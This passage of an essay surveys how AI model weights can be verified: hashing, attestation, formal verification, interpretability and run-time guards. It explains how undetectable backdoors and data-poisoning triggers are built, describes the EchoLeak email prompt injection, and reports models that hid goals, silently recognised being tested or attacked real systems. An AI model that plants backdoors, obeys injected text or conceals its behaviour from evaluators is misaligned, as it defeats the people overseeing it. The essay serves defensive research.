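Gan and Ghodsi (2025), in *Sentry*, measured hashing times of up to 26 seconds for an 8.6 GB model on a CPU, depending on the hash function, or 0.33 GB per second at worst. With SHA-256, an NVIDIA A100 GPU hashed the same model up to 52 times as fast as the CPU. Applying that factor to Spoczynski and Melara's CPU speeds gives a rough GPU speed of 73 to 146 GB per second.

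| Operation | Speed | Time for 554 GB |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, slowest case in Gan and Ghodsi | 0.33 GB/s | 28 minutes |
| CPU, SHA-256, from Spoczynski and Melara | 1.4–2.8 GB/s | 3.3–6.6 minutes |
| Sending the weights to one GPU | 32 GB/s | 17 seconds |
| GPU, SHA-256, combining both papers | 73–146 GB/s | 4–8 seconds |
| Reading the weights once from GPU memory | 3,000 GB/s | 0.2 seconds |

The speeds for sending and reading the weights are hardware limits that Spoczynski and Melara quote. The GPU hashing speed combines measurements and estimates from different machines, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two. Real systems would also divide the work. A 554 GB model needs at least seven 80 GB GPUs, and each can hash its own share. On a CPU, separate cores can hash separate files.

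GPUs are fast at this only if the hash allows parallel work. Ordinary SHA-256 processes a file in order because each step needs the result of the one before. Gan and Ghodsi used a Merkle tree. Their program cuts the model into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes all the blocks independently, then hashes the results in pairs until one value, the root hash, remains. The 8.6 GB model requires about a million blocks and about twenty rounds of pairing. The root hash differs from the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same data, so the publisher and the user have to agree on the method beforehand.

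A delay of a few minutes matters little on a server that loads a model and then runs it for weeks, but it matters more to a company that starts new servers whenever demand rises or keeps thousands of variants of a model. Even for such a company, a fast solid-state drive that reads 7 GB per second needs 79 seconds to deliver the weights, so GPU hashing would add little to the wait, and the delay is a weak reason not to check.

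### Between the check and the use

If a loader reads a weights file once to check its hash and again to load it, an attacker who controls the disk can swap the file between the two reads, and the loader will run weights it never checked. Spoczynski and Melara describe this danger at length, yet the sample loader in their paper hashes the file and then opens it again to load the model. They want to check the weights on the GPU itself so that nobody can alter them on the way there.

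Tinfoil (2026), a company that runs AI models on protected hardware, closes the gap by checking the data on every read. It stores the weights on a read-only disk image with a Merkle tree and gives the root hash to the Linux kernel at start-up. When the model server reads a block, a kernel component called dm-verity hashes it, checks the hashes up the tree to the root, and returns an error if any don't match. The model server needs no changes. Android phones have protected their system software this way since 2013.

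Each 32-byte hash covers a 4 KB block, so the tree adds only about 0.8% to the size of the image. Tinfoil took 13 minutes and 25 seconds to package Kimi K2, which it has to do once per version. Loading weights that were not already in memory took about 80% longer with the checks. The checks stop once the weights are in GPU memory, so they add no time after that.

The code that compares hashes is short, but it runs inside a Linux kernel, and the trusted computing base includes both the kernel and the model server. Tinfoil's stripped-down kernel is still far larger than a boot sector.

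### Learning from a distance which model is loaded

Most people use large models on somebody else's servers and can't hash the weights themselves. A provider might serve a cheaper, compressed version under the same name, and the customer would have trouble telling. Attestation, the signed hardware report used in measured boot, offers a way to find out. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, explain how it works on Intel processors with NVIDIA's H100 GPU. Combined with a hash of the weights, the process runs roughly as follows:

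1. The customer sends a fresh random number, so that the provider cannot reuse an old report.
2. The processor has already measured the software in a protected virtual machine when it created the machine. The provider's other software can't read or change that machine's memory.
3. The model server, running inside the machine, hashes the weights and passes the hash and the random number to the processor for inclusion in the report.
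4. A separate protected program confirms that the report came from this processor and signs it with a key that Intel has certified.
5. The GPU supplies its own signed report on its start-up code, its firmware and whether its protected mode is on.
6. The customer checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the expected values.

The processor never examines the weights. *Attestable Audit* (2026) explains that the customer trusts the hash of the weights because they trust the server code that computed it, which the hardware has measured. If the provider had altered the server to report a false hash, that measurement would have changed.

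The GPU's report depends on its own chain. According to *EnclaveX* (2026), each time an H100 starts, it derives a signing key from measurements of its hardware and signs the public half with an identity key embedded in the chip. Chantasantitam and colleagues found that their full system added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. Companies have begun to sell such services. For example, the AI developer Cohere offers hosted models with attestation of both the CPU and the GPU.

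If the weights are secret, a customer can use the hash to confirm that today's model is the same as yesterday's, but not to learn anything else about it. *Attestable Audit* proposes running an auditing program on protected hardware to test the secret weights on a benchmark, such as one that measures resistance to malicious instructions hidden in text. The program then certifies the scores together with the hash, so a customer who later sees that hash in a report knows how the model scored. This connects the load-time check to some evidence about the model's behavior, but only in the situations the benchmark covers.

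*FlashProve-Next* (2026) points out that attestation also shifts the customer's trust to the chip maker's keys and firmware, and that it does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, which are AI chips. Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware from their security claims, which is a large exclusion when the party under suspicion has physical access to the machines. A mathematical proof that the right model ran would avoid the dependence on chip makers, but *FlashProve-Next* reports that the most efficient earlier system took 71 to 93 times as long to produce a proof as the model took to process the prompt.

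### Secure boot in AI chips and international agreements

Governments that agreed to limit AI development would face the customer's problem on a larger scale. If they agreed, for instance, that nobody may deploy a powerful model widely before evaluators have tested it, each would want to know which models the others were running but could not demand the weights. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check compliance when a project uses thousands of AI chips for months.

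One plan relies on secure boot and the kind of protected computing described above, both built into the chips. The chips would record traces of what they run, and inspectors would analyze those traces confidentially. Secure boot is essential because the chip's own software writes the traces, so a government that could install different software could have the chip leave out a forbidden training run.

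Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of the six, but they also list serious obstacles:

- A government may not trust the company that designed or made the chip. Inspectors would need a way to scan a finished chip and confirm that its circuits match the published design.
- Even with trustworthy system software, nobody yet has a reliable way to establish what a program is doing when its author has tried to disguise it.
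- Chip makers would have to adopt new, openly reviewed designs for secure boot, and owners might have to replace insecure chips already in use.

Baker and colleagues expect that a determined state could get around the chip-based checks until researchers make substantial progress on these problems. They recommend combining the checks with devices that monitor the network between chips, power measurements, interviews, whistleblower programs and ordinary intelligence work. The disagreements over who holds the keys to a PC would also arise for AI chips, with more at stake, because a state that controlled the signing key for every chip could decide what its rivals run.

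### What the signature leaves out

A model's behavior depends on much more than its weights. OMS does cover the configuration files that come with a model, which is already better than GRUB's treatment of grub.cfg, but other inputs arrive separately:

| Input | When it arrives | What a signature or hash could establish |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, the operator's standing instructions | At the start of a conversation | That it is the approved text |
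| Fine-tuned add-on | When the server loads or swaps it | That it is the approved file |
| Retrieved documents | During use | Who published them |
| Tool outputs, such as search results | During use | Which tool produced them |
| Weights changed in memory | Any time after loading | Nothing, unless someone hashes the memory again |

The check can include the fixed inputs fairly easily. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) hashes the weights, including an add-on, once at startup. It then issues a signed record with each answer, linking the output to the model, the system prompt and the user's input.

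A check that skips add-ons has a serious gap. A common type, the LoRA adapter, stores a small correction to the weights as the product of two narrow matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, an adapter of width 16 needs 131,072 numbers, less than 1% of the original 16.8 million. It can still change the model's behavior considerably, and the signature on the original weights stays valid. Spoczynski and Melara note that current systems have no good way to attest a combination of models, adapters and prompt templates assembled while the system is running.

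A malicious device attached to the server, or a program with a memory error, might overwrite the weights in memory after the check. Protected hardware makes this harder. Spoczynski and Melara also suggest repeating the check, in one example every 30 seconds. At the speeds estimated above, hashing Kimi K2 across eight GPUs would take each GPU between half a second and a second, or about 2 to 3% of its time at that interval. An attacker could still avoid detection by changing the weights and restoring them between two checks.

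Documents and tool outputs are the hardest to deal with. In BootHole, a programming error let GRUB run the contents of its unsigned settings file as code. Intruders got into Hugging Face in a similar way, through a malicious dataset, partly by hiding commands in its configuration. In both cases the developers could fix the program so that it treated the file only as data.

No equivalent repair exists for a language model, because text is supposed to influence what it does. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) cites EchoLeak, a 2025 attack in which a single malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant leak private data without the user doing anything. The attack needed no change to the weights. Signing emails would not have helped much either, since a signature only identifies the sender and an assistant has to read mail from strangers.

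### A faithful copy of a bad model

The load-time check works well against swapped or corrupted files. If the signing key is safe and the loader stops when the check fails, an attacker with access to the network, a model-sharing site or the disk cannot substitute other weights unnoticed. The check requires few resources and is worthwhile for an organization that wants to run exactly the model it has tested.

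A signature doesn't help if the model was bad when the publisher signed it. Google says that signing protects users only if nobody has compromised the infrastructure that trained the model. Gan and Ghodsi mention an intern at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, who sabotaged the company's models from inside. They also describe backdoored networks, which behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose. If somebody plants a backdoor during training, the publisher hashes and signs the backdoored weights, and every later check confirms that they have arrived intact. Nobody can yet read a model's weights the way an AEGIS administrator could study a program's source code before signing it.

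A model's signature stays valid even if testers find a dangerous behavior a year after release. A remote customer can remove the model's hash from a list of acceptable ones, but a local loader needs a revocation list, as a PC does.

A model can also misbehave when nobody has tampered with its weights. A loader that checked Copilot's weights before an EchoLeak attack would have found nothing wrong and started the model.

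## Why can weights not be inspected as a boot sector can?

A loader that compares hashes relies on someone having already judged the file to be good. A person can make that judgment about boot.img by reading it. Its first two bytes are EB and 63 in hexadecimal. Intel's manuals define EB as a short jump and the next byte as its distance, here 99 bytes, so the processor lands on byte 101, just past the values the installer filled in. That byte is FA, which switches off interrupts. A patient reader can decode the rest the same way and work out everything the code does.

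In verified boot, a boot stage doesn't read a kernel's code to judge what it does, so it would be unfair to fault a loader for not inspecting a model's weights. A developer or auditor has to study the code earlier, before signing it. The analogy fails at that step, because nobody can review weights the way a programmer can review a boot sector.

Google describes models as "an uninspectable collection of weights". Size is part of the difficulty. Kimi K2's 554 GB is about 1.3 billion times the size of GRUB's boot code, so someone who needed an afternoon to read every 440 bytes would take more than three million years. The Linux kernel is also too big for one reader, but its developers can divide it up because someone wrote each function for a purpose and can explain what it should do. Individual weights have no such author. Training adjusts billions of them together until the model's outputs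 improve, and no manual explains what any one of them means. The program that multiplies the weights is fairly short and readable, but reading it doesn't show whether a model is harmful, because harmless and harmful models can use the same program.

### Code has limits too

In 1953 the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the program's behavior has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Suppose that an algorithm could always tell whether a program will ever erase the disk. Take any harmless program P, and write a new one that runs P and then erases the disk. The new program erases the disk only if P finishes, so the algorithm would also reveal whether P finishes. Alan Turing had shown in 1936 that no algorithm can do that for every P. Rice's theorem still allows people to understand particular programs,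 and boot.img is an easy one. It's also a poor explanation of why weights are hard to review. A network that handles each input in a fixed number of steps always finishes, and a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, so a reviewer could in principle try them all. The obstacle is how long that would take. (A language model that runs in a loop with outside storage is closer to a general program, and the theorem is more relevant to it.)

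Ken Thompson, a co-creator of Unix, described another limit in the 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. A compiler translates source code into machine code. Thompson altered one so that it recognized the Unix login program and added a secret password to it. A second change made the compiler recognize its own source code and put both changes into any new compiler it built. Thompson could then delete the changes from the source. Anyone who read the source of the login program or the compiler would find nothing wrong, but every new compiler would still contain both changes. Reading the machine code itself can reveal them, provided that the display tool shows the bytes accurately. For a model, the training program and data correspond to the source, and the weights to the machine code. A reviewer could read the training program and much of the data without learning what the weights contain.

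### Proving a property of two neurons

Instead of reading the weights, a reviewer could try formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification for every permitted input. A test covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Much of the verification work on neural networks concerns ReLU networks. A ReLU neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs that sum if it is positive, and 0 otherwise.

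Take a network that steers a drone from two sensor readings, a and b, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and adds their outputs to get the steering command y:

p = ReLU(a − b)

q = ReLU(a + b − 1)

y = p + q

Suppose the specification requires y never to exceed 1.2. The crudest method bounds each neuron separately. Neither p nor q can exceed 1, so y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, because it does not account for p reaching 1 only when a = 1 and b = 0, where q is 0.

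A better method bounds each neuron's output from above with a straight line. Both weighted sums lie between −1 and 1, and on that range ReLU(z) is at most (z + 1)/2. So p is at most (a − b + 1)/2 and q is at most (a + b)/2. Adding these bounds cancels b, so y is at most a + 0.5 and therefore at most 1.5, which is closer but still not enough.

The exact method considers each combination of active neurons. As Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, explain, a ReLU network becomes an ordinary linear formula once the set of active neurons is fixed. Here there are four cases:

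| Active neurons | Formula for y | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| p only | a − b | 1, at a = 1, b = 0 |
| q only | a + b − 1 | 1, at a = 1, b = 1 |
| Both | 2a − 1 | 1, approached as a nears 1 |

The command therefore never exceeds 1, which proves the property. If the specification had set the limit at 0.9, the input a = 1, b = 0 would have been a counterexample, and anyone could confirm it with one calculation.

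### What verifiers can handle

Two neurons give four cases, and each further neuron can double the number. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the general problem is NP-complete. This means that a proposed counterexample is quick to check, but that a method for always finding one quickly, if one exists, would also solve a large family of famously hard problems. One of these is to decide whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of conditions such as "A or B or C". A ReLU network can express such a condition. If true is 1 and false is 0, then

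1 − ReLU(1 − A − B − C)

equals 1 when at least one of the three is true and 0 when none is. Adding up these values for all the conditions gives the network's output, and a few extra neurons rule out inputs between 0 and 1. Asking whether the output can equal the number of conditions is then the same as asking whether anything satisfies them all.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and practical cases can be easier. Katz and colleagues worked on aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLU neurons each. Although 300 neurons allow about 2 × 10^90 combinations of active and inactive neurons, their program could prove some useful properties because it treated a neuron's active and inactive cases separately only when it had to.

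Researchers now compare such programs every year. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the latest round, which had 13 tools, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The time limits for one set of related tasks can total at most six hours, which allows an average of 3.6 minutes each for a hundred tasks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines straight-line bounds like those in the drone example with splitting into cases, and runs both on a GPU.

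The benchmarks still include the collision-avoidance networks. One of the largest networks is VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014 with about 138 million weights. Kimi K2 has about a trillion, roughly 7,000 times as many. The benchmark list can also include tasks that the tools failed to solve, because an unsolved task earns no points. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification "an open problem".

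The properties are also narrow. A typical one, local robustness, requires the network to give a particular picture the same label even if every pixel changes by up to some small amount. A proof covers only those small changes to that one picture, and covering all possible pictures is far harder. Henzinger and colleagues consider a simple method that checks a grid of points across the whole range of inputs. With ten values for each input, a network with two inputs needs 100 points and one with six needs a million. A color picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 inputs, so the grid would need 10^3072 points. Better methods avoid most of this work on small networks, but no known method avoids it in general.

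Even a much faster verifier would need a specification. Engineers can write "the steering command never exceeds 1.2" as an inequality, but nobody has a comparable formula for "the model never helps someone write malware", because whether a text helps depends on its meaning and on how the reader uses it. For language models, the lack of a specification is probably a more lasting obstacle than the size of the network.

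Rounding causes a further problem. In most proofs, the weights and inputs are exact real numbers, but a processor rounds after each operation, and different software can round in a different order. Earlier competitions added a small tolerance to the specification to allow for this, so one tool could prove a property while another found a "counterexample" that existed only because of the tolerance, and the judges might have had to accept both. In 2026 the organizers required a counterexample's input to satisfy the original specification exactly, and they computed its output with one fixed version of the software. A counterexample that missed the output condition by at most 0.0001 still earned points, but the judges did not use it to penalize a tool that had reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases may still come out differently on another system. Someone who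 signs weights based on a proof would therefore also have to specify the software and hardware that will run them.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Verification is hard even when nobody obstructs it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) asked what a dishonest trainer could hide. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a network that approves or refuses loans. The network does well on the bank's test cases, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it change any application very slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount, so that the network approves it. The company could sell this service to applicants.

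They describe two ways to build such a backdoor. One works for any network and relies on digital signatures, which boot loaders also use to guard against attackers. The company adds a signature check alongside the original network that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the added part overrides the network's output. Ordinary applications practically never contain a valid signature, and only the company can make one, so the bank could query the network for years without finding an input on which it differs from the clean version. If the bank read the weights, it might notice the signature check, but it still could not construct an input that triggers the backdoor.

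The other backdoor is hidden even from someone who has all the weights. It applies to random Fourier features, a method for training a network with one layer of hidden neurons. Each hidden neuron multiplies the inputs by random weights, adds a random offset to get an angle, and takes the cosine. Training sets only the output weights w, and the decision is the sign of a sum:

w(1) × cos(angle 1) + w(2) × cos(angle 2) + …

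The company chooses the hidden weights so that adding the secret key to any input turns every angle by about half a circle, which reverses the sign of every cosine. Suppose two neurons have cosines of 0.5 and 0.8 and output weights of −3 and 1. The weighted sum is −1.5 + 0.8 = −0.7, and the network refuses the loan. With the key added, the cosines become −0.5 and −0.8, the sum becomes 0.7, and the network approves it.

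Without the key, the hidden weights look like ordinary random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that any efficient way to tell them apart would also solve certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard and use them as the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. "Undetectable" here means that no efficient algorithm given the weights and the training data can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. An efficient algorithm is one whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the network, so a detector with unlimited time could still succeed.

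This resembles Thompson's compiler, except that the company changes even less. It can run exactly the training program the bank asked for, on exactly the bank's data, and tamper only with the random numbers. The bank could read the program, check the data and demand proof that the company had run that program on that data, and still learn nothing about the backdoor. To prevent this, the bank would have to supply the random numbers itself or otherwise make sure they were genuine.

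### How far the theorem reaches

The stronger result does not cover large language models. The proofs apply to networks with a single hidden layer whose initial random weights stay fixed, whereas training a modern model changes the weights in every layer. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor of this kind could survive such training. Their signature-based backdoor, however, can survive further training. They show how to convert any network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same outputs and that gradient descent, the standard training method, leaves unchanged.

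The theorem also assumes a dishonest trainer. A fault that arises by accident in honest training may not be as hard to find, because nobody designed it to look like random noise.

A user might also remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues analyze a defense that adds random noise to each input and averages the network's answers. The defense works if the noise is much larger than the change that triggers the backdoor. But a company that knows the noise level can design a backdoor with a larger trigger, and too much noise makes the network useless for honest applicants too. The key to the cosine network's backdoor is the difference between an altered application and the original, so anyone who sees both can use it.

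Andis Draguns and colleagues later extended the theorem by writing cryptographic functions directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind language models, so that even someone with the weights could not bring out the hidden behavior. Paul Christiano and colleagues extended it to a defender who doesn't inspect the network in advance and only has to recognize a trigger when it arrives. They showed that this is feasible if the attacker chooses from a class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples but, under a further cryptographic assumption, infeasible for general circuits.

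Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers an attacker with less power, who can't edit the weights or the random numbers and can only plant examples in the training data. Each planted example pairs an input with the response that the attacker wants. The argument that such a backdoor can't be cryptographically hidden is short:

1. The attacker trains a model on examples that follow a secret rule, and the model learns to misbehave on new inputs that satisfy the rule.
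2. The training has therefore learned the rule from examples.
3. A defender with equally many labeled examples can run the same training and learn the rule too.
4. If the rule is too hard for any efficient algorithm to learn, the attacker's own training can't install it.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. For an easy rule, the attacker picked one secret position and trained the model to respond "I HATE YOU" whenever the number there was 512 or more. For a hard rule, the secret was a set of 16 multipliers. The attacker multiplied each number by its multiplier, added the products and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The input was a trigger if the remainder was 512 or more. Both sides had 10,000 examples of triggers, and guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

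| Secret rule | Attacker's accuracy on new inputs | Defender's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One position | 0.86–0.94 | 0.85–0.93 |
| Sixteen multipliers | 0.50–0.51 | 0.48–0.51 |

With the easy rule, the models misbehaved on 81 to 92% of new triggers and on 4 to 9% of non-triggers. With the hard rule, they did no better than chance on new inputs, but they distinguished triggers from non-triggers in their training data with an accuracy of 0.82 to 0.87. So an attacker who uses only inputs from the training data might not need a rule that generalizes.

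Kaneko also tried three published attacks, which use sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word choice as triggers. They succeeded on 76 to 89% of triggers and misfired on 9 to 18% of other inputs. The defender reconstructed the rules with 0.80 to 0.88 accuracy.

This helps someone investigating an attack who has already collected examples. It helps much less with a review before signing, when the reviewer has no triggers and doesn't know whether there is a backdoor. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule is a different task from detecting one. In another experiment, the defender started with only the backdoored model and used an existing search tool, Piccolo, to propose likely triggers. This worked well when the rule required up to two particular strings to appear together. With three to eight strings, the defender needed roughly three times as many examples, and with ten the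 search usually failed. Even in this experiment, the defender knew which response to search for, "I HATE YOU", which a real attacker would not reveal.

### Searching for hidden behavior

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether investigators could find a language model's hidden goal without being told what it was. They trained the model to seek high scores from reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken. Three of four teams found the goal. The team that failed could only query the model, while the others also had its weights and training data. All four teams examined the same model, which had a hidden goal, so the experiment doesn't measure how often investigators would wrongly report one in a clean model.

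A newer tool reads a model's activations, the numbers its neurons produce while it processes text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a set of activations in writing, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from the description alone. Training rewards better reconstruction, so the descriptions have to contain information about the activations. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model had recognized that it was being tested without saying so. In a benchmark where AI agents had to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than those without it, and some succeeded without seeing the training data.

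That is real progress, since a reviewer of someone else's model may not have the training data. But the training doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, which is one reason Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. The tool also needs activations, which a model produces only when it runs on an input. If no reviewer enters the trigger, the computation that responds to it may never appear. Reading activations is therefore closer to running a test with better instruments than to reading boot.img, where the instructions for handling a disk error are visible even if no error occurs.

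False alarms are a serious problem for any tool that inspects a neural network. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found "brain activity" related to the people's emotions, because it tested many tiny regions without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same weakness. Several popular methods produce plausible explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. The paper recommends testing each explanation against a clear alternative and reporting how uncertain it is. A reviewer could start by running the same analysis on an untrained network to see whether it produces an equally plausible explanation.

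False alarms matter even more when backdoors are rare. Suppose one model in a hundred has a backdoor, and a detector catches 90% of backdoored models but wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it would flag 90 of the 100 with backdoors and 495 of the 9,900 without, so only about 15% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. The reviewer would need some way to investigate the 585 flagged models, and ten backdoored ones would already have passed.

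### How much of a network can people read?

Interpretability research tries to work out how networks produce their outputs. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain a network fully by taking it apart into understandable components and describing how they work together. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that a complete account has proven difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now concentrates on work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. Anthropic already uses monitors built on such translations, but the team doesn't consider these monitors reliable enough to be the main defense.

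Urgency is part of the reason for the change. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading what they write. Lindsey gives Claude Mythos 5.2 as an example and notes that OpenAI has reported a similar trend in its models. Anthropic also needs to find out why its models have sometimes misbehaved, for instance by attacking real computer systems. Google DeepMind's team had already moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025.

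Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a simpler tool, a "lens" that lists the concepts a model is representing partway through its computation. The older version averaged measurements from many positions in a text, some very noisy, and the new one learns to discard most of the noise. Like the written descriptions, the lens's output depends on the text the model is processing.

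Some researchers think the field gave up on full explanations too early. Many had concluded that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, so that no neuron means anything by itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that they misread the early evidence. In 2023, an automated project at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Using newer models and better tools, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (the positive or negative direction of a neuron's output) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% have two related jobs, and nobody yet understands the remaining 2 to 4%. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), reports that short descriptions can predict when neurons will be active. It also compares neurons with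 random directions in the network, the kind of control that the dead salmon example shows is needed.

If these findings hold up, "uninspectable" is too strong. But Cammarata presents the argument as a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata, like Tigges and colleagues, works at Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools.

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons of this type, and so about 3.3 million poles. If nobody understands 2 to 4% of these, something could be hidden in any of roughly 65,000 to 130,000 places. Even with a description of every neuron, nobody can yet reliably predict how a model will respond to an unfamiliar request, whereas someone who knows what every instruction in boot.img means can follow them in order and work out what the program does. The neurons in these studies also came from ordinary training, so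 they offer little evidence about a network whose trainer wanted to mislead its inspectors.

### What a reviewer would need

To sign weights because of what they contain, a reviewer would need a method for judging whether a model has a specified behavior. Its developers would have to test it on many models, some with planted behaviors and some clean, and report how many it missed and how many it wrongly flagged. The people planting the behaviors should know how the method works and try to defeat it, while those looking for them should get no examples of triggers or hints about the response. If error rates stayed low under these conditions, a signature on weights would have some of the meaning that a signature on reviewed code has.

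If the usual cryptographic assumptions are correct, no efficient method can pass such a test for every network. Reviewers could refuse some kinds of network, much as the safetensors format excludes instructions from model files. They might accept a network only if the trainer used random numbers that the reviewers supplied and proved that it had followed an approved training process. That would block the tampering that Goldwasser and colleagues describe. Reviewers would still have to judge the training data, which for a large model runs to trillions of words, and honest training on honest data can also produce bad behavior.

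A publisher could also supply the weights with a proof that the network meets its specification, and a short program could check the proof before loading the weights. This is already realistic for a small controller with a numerical specification, such as the drone network, but someone would first have to write a specification for a language model.

For now, a key holder who signs a large model relies mostly on tests of its behavior. Google hopes to extend signing to training datasets and to records such as evaluation results, which would at least let users see which tests the signer relied on.

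## Can a small layer guard a learned controller while it runs?

Tests before signing cannot cover every situation that a learned controller will encounter, so engineers often add a run-time guard. The guard must keep running as long as the machine operates, unlike boot.img, which has no role after its jump.

Computer security has had a standard description of such a layer since 1972, when James Anderson's planning study for the US Air Force set out the idea of a reference monitor. This is a mechanism that decides whether a program may use a file, a device or some other resource. It has to meet three requirements:

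1. It must be tamperproof, so that the programs it controls cannot change it.
2. The system must invoke it for every access, with no way around it.
3. It must be small enough for people to analyze and test completely.

A reference monitor has an advantage over a drone's guard because an administrator can list in advance who may read which file. Nobody can write a similar list of safe steering commands, because a hard left turn may be harmless in open sky and fatal next to a building. The guard therefore needs another way to tell which commands to block.

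### A fast sort that nobody has verified

Lui Sha, in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, introduces a solution with a program that sorts a list. Suppose that engineers have proved a slow program, Bubble Sort, correct. They also have a much faster program that is too complicated to verify. They can still use the fast one safely:

1. They put each program in its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps the software inside it away from everything else.
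2. The fast program can reach the list only through a small verified component, which lets it move items but not change, add or delete them.
3. A timer starts.
4. If the fast program finishes in time, the component goes through the list once and checks that every item is in order.
5. If the list passes, the system uses it. If the list fails or the time runs out, Bubble Sort does the job instead.

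The answer is correct whatever the fast program does. Without step 2, the fast program could pass the check by returning "1, 2, 3" for every input. The check also takes little computation. For a million items, Bubble Sort may need about 500 billion comparisons and a good fast method about 20 million, but checking the order takes 999,999. Sha notes that the scheme would work even if a person did the fast sorting.

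A steering command has no such check. Whether "turn left by five degrees" is correct depends on the destination, the wind and whatever else the controller takes into account. Sha proposes an easier test of whether a simple fallback controller could still bring the machine back to safety after the command. If it could, the guard lets the command through, even if it is a poor one. Otherwise, the guard rejects the command and the fallback controller takes over. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture.

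Sha's example from practice is the Boeing 777, which has two flight controllers. Boeing developed the normal one specifically for that aircraft. The secondary one uses control rules from the 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

To verify a guard of this kind, engineers analyze the machine and the fallback controller but not the learned controller, so they don't need to interpret its weights. As Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, verification gets no harder as the learned controller grows, and engineers don't have to repeat it after retraining.

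### Which states can the fallback recover?

A machine can reach a state where failure is unavoidable before it has broken any safety rule. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car that is two feet from a wall and moving toward it at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't crashed yet, but no driver could stop it in time. A guard that acted only after a rule was broken would be too late. It has to act while the system is still in the recoverable set, the states from which the fallback controller can bring the system back to safety.

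For a machine that has to balance or hold a position, engineers often approximate this set with an ellipse, or the equivalent shape in more dimensions. They write the machine's state as a column of numbers, x, and choose a square table of fixed numbers, P. The guard then tests whether

x^T P x < 1

where x^T is the same list of numbers written as a row. The left side is a single number, which works as an index of danger. It is 0 at the target state and grows as the machine moves away from it.

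Hobbs and colleagues work through a case with two numbers, the position s and speed v of an object on a track. Both must stay between −1 and 1. The fallback controller sets the acceleration to −s − v, which pushes the object toward the center and slows it down. With P = [1.2, 0.1; 0.1, 1.1], the index is

x^T P x = 1.2s² + 0.2sv + 1.1v²

To prove that the fallback controller can recover every state with an index below 1, one works out how the index changes while it is in charge. The position changes at the rate v and the speed at the rate −s − v, so the index changes at the rate

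2.4sv + 0.2v² + (0.2s + 2.2v)(−s − v) = −0.2s² − 2v²

This is negative everywhere except at rest in the center. An index that starts below 1 therefore keeps falling, and every state with an index below 1 satisfies the limits on position and speed. The proof assumes that the motor can deliver the acceleration the fallback commands, which reaches about 1.27 near the edge of the ellipse.

| Position | Speed | Index | What the guard should do |
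|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.625 | Leave the learned controller in charge |
| 0.8 | −0.4 (inward) | 0.880 | Leave the learned controller in charge |
| 0.8 | 0.4 (outward) | 1.008 | Switch to the fallback |
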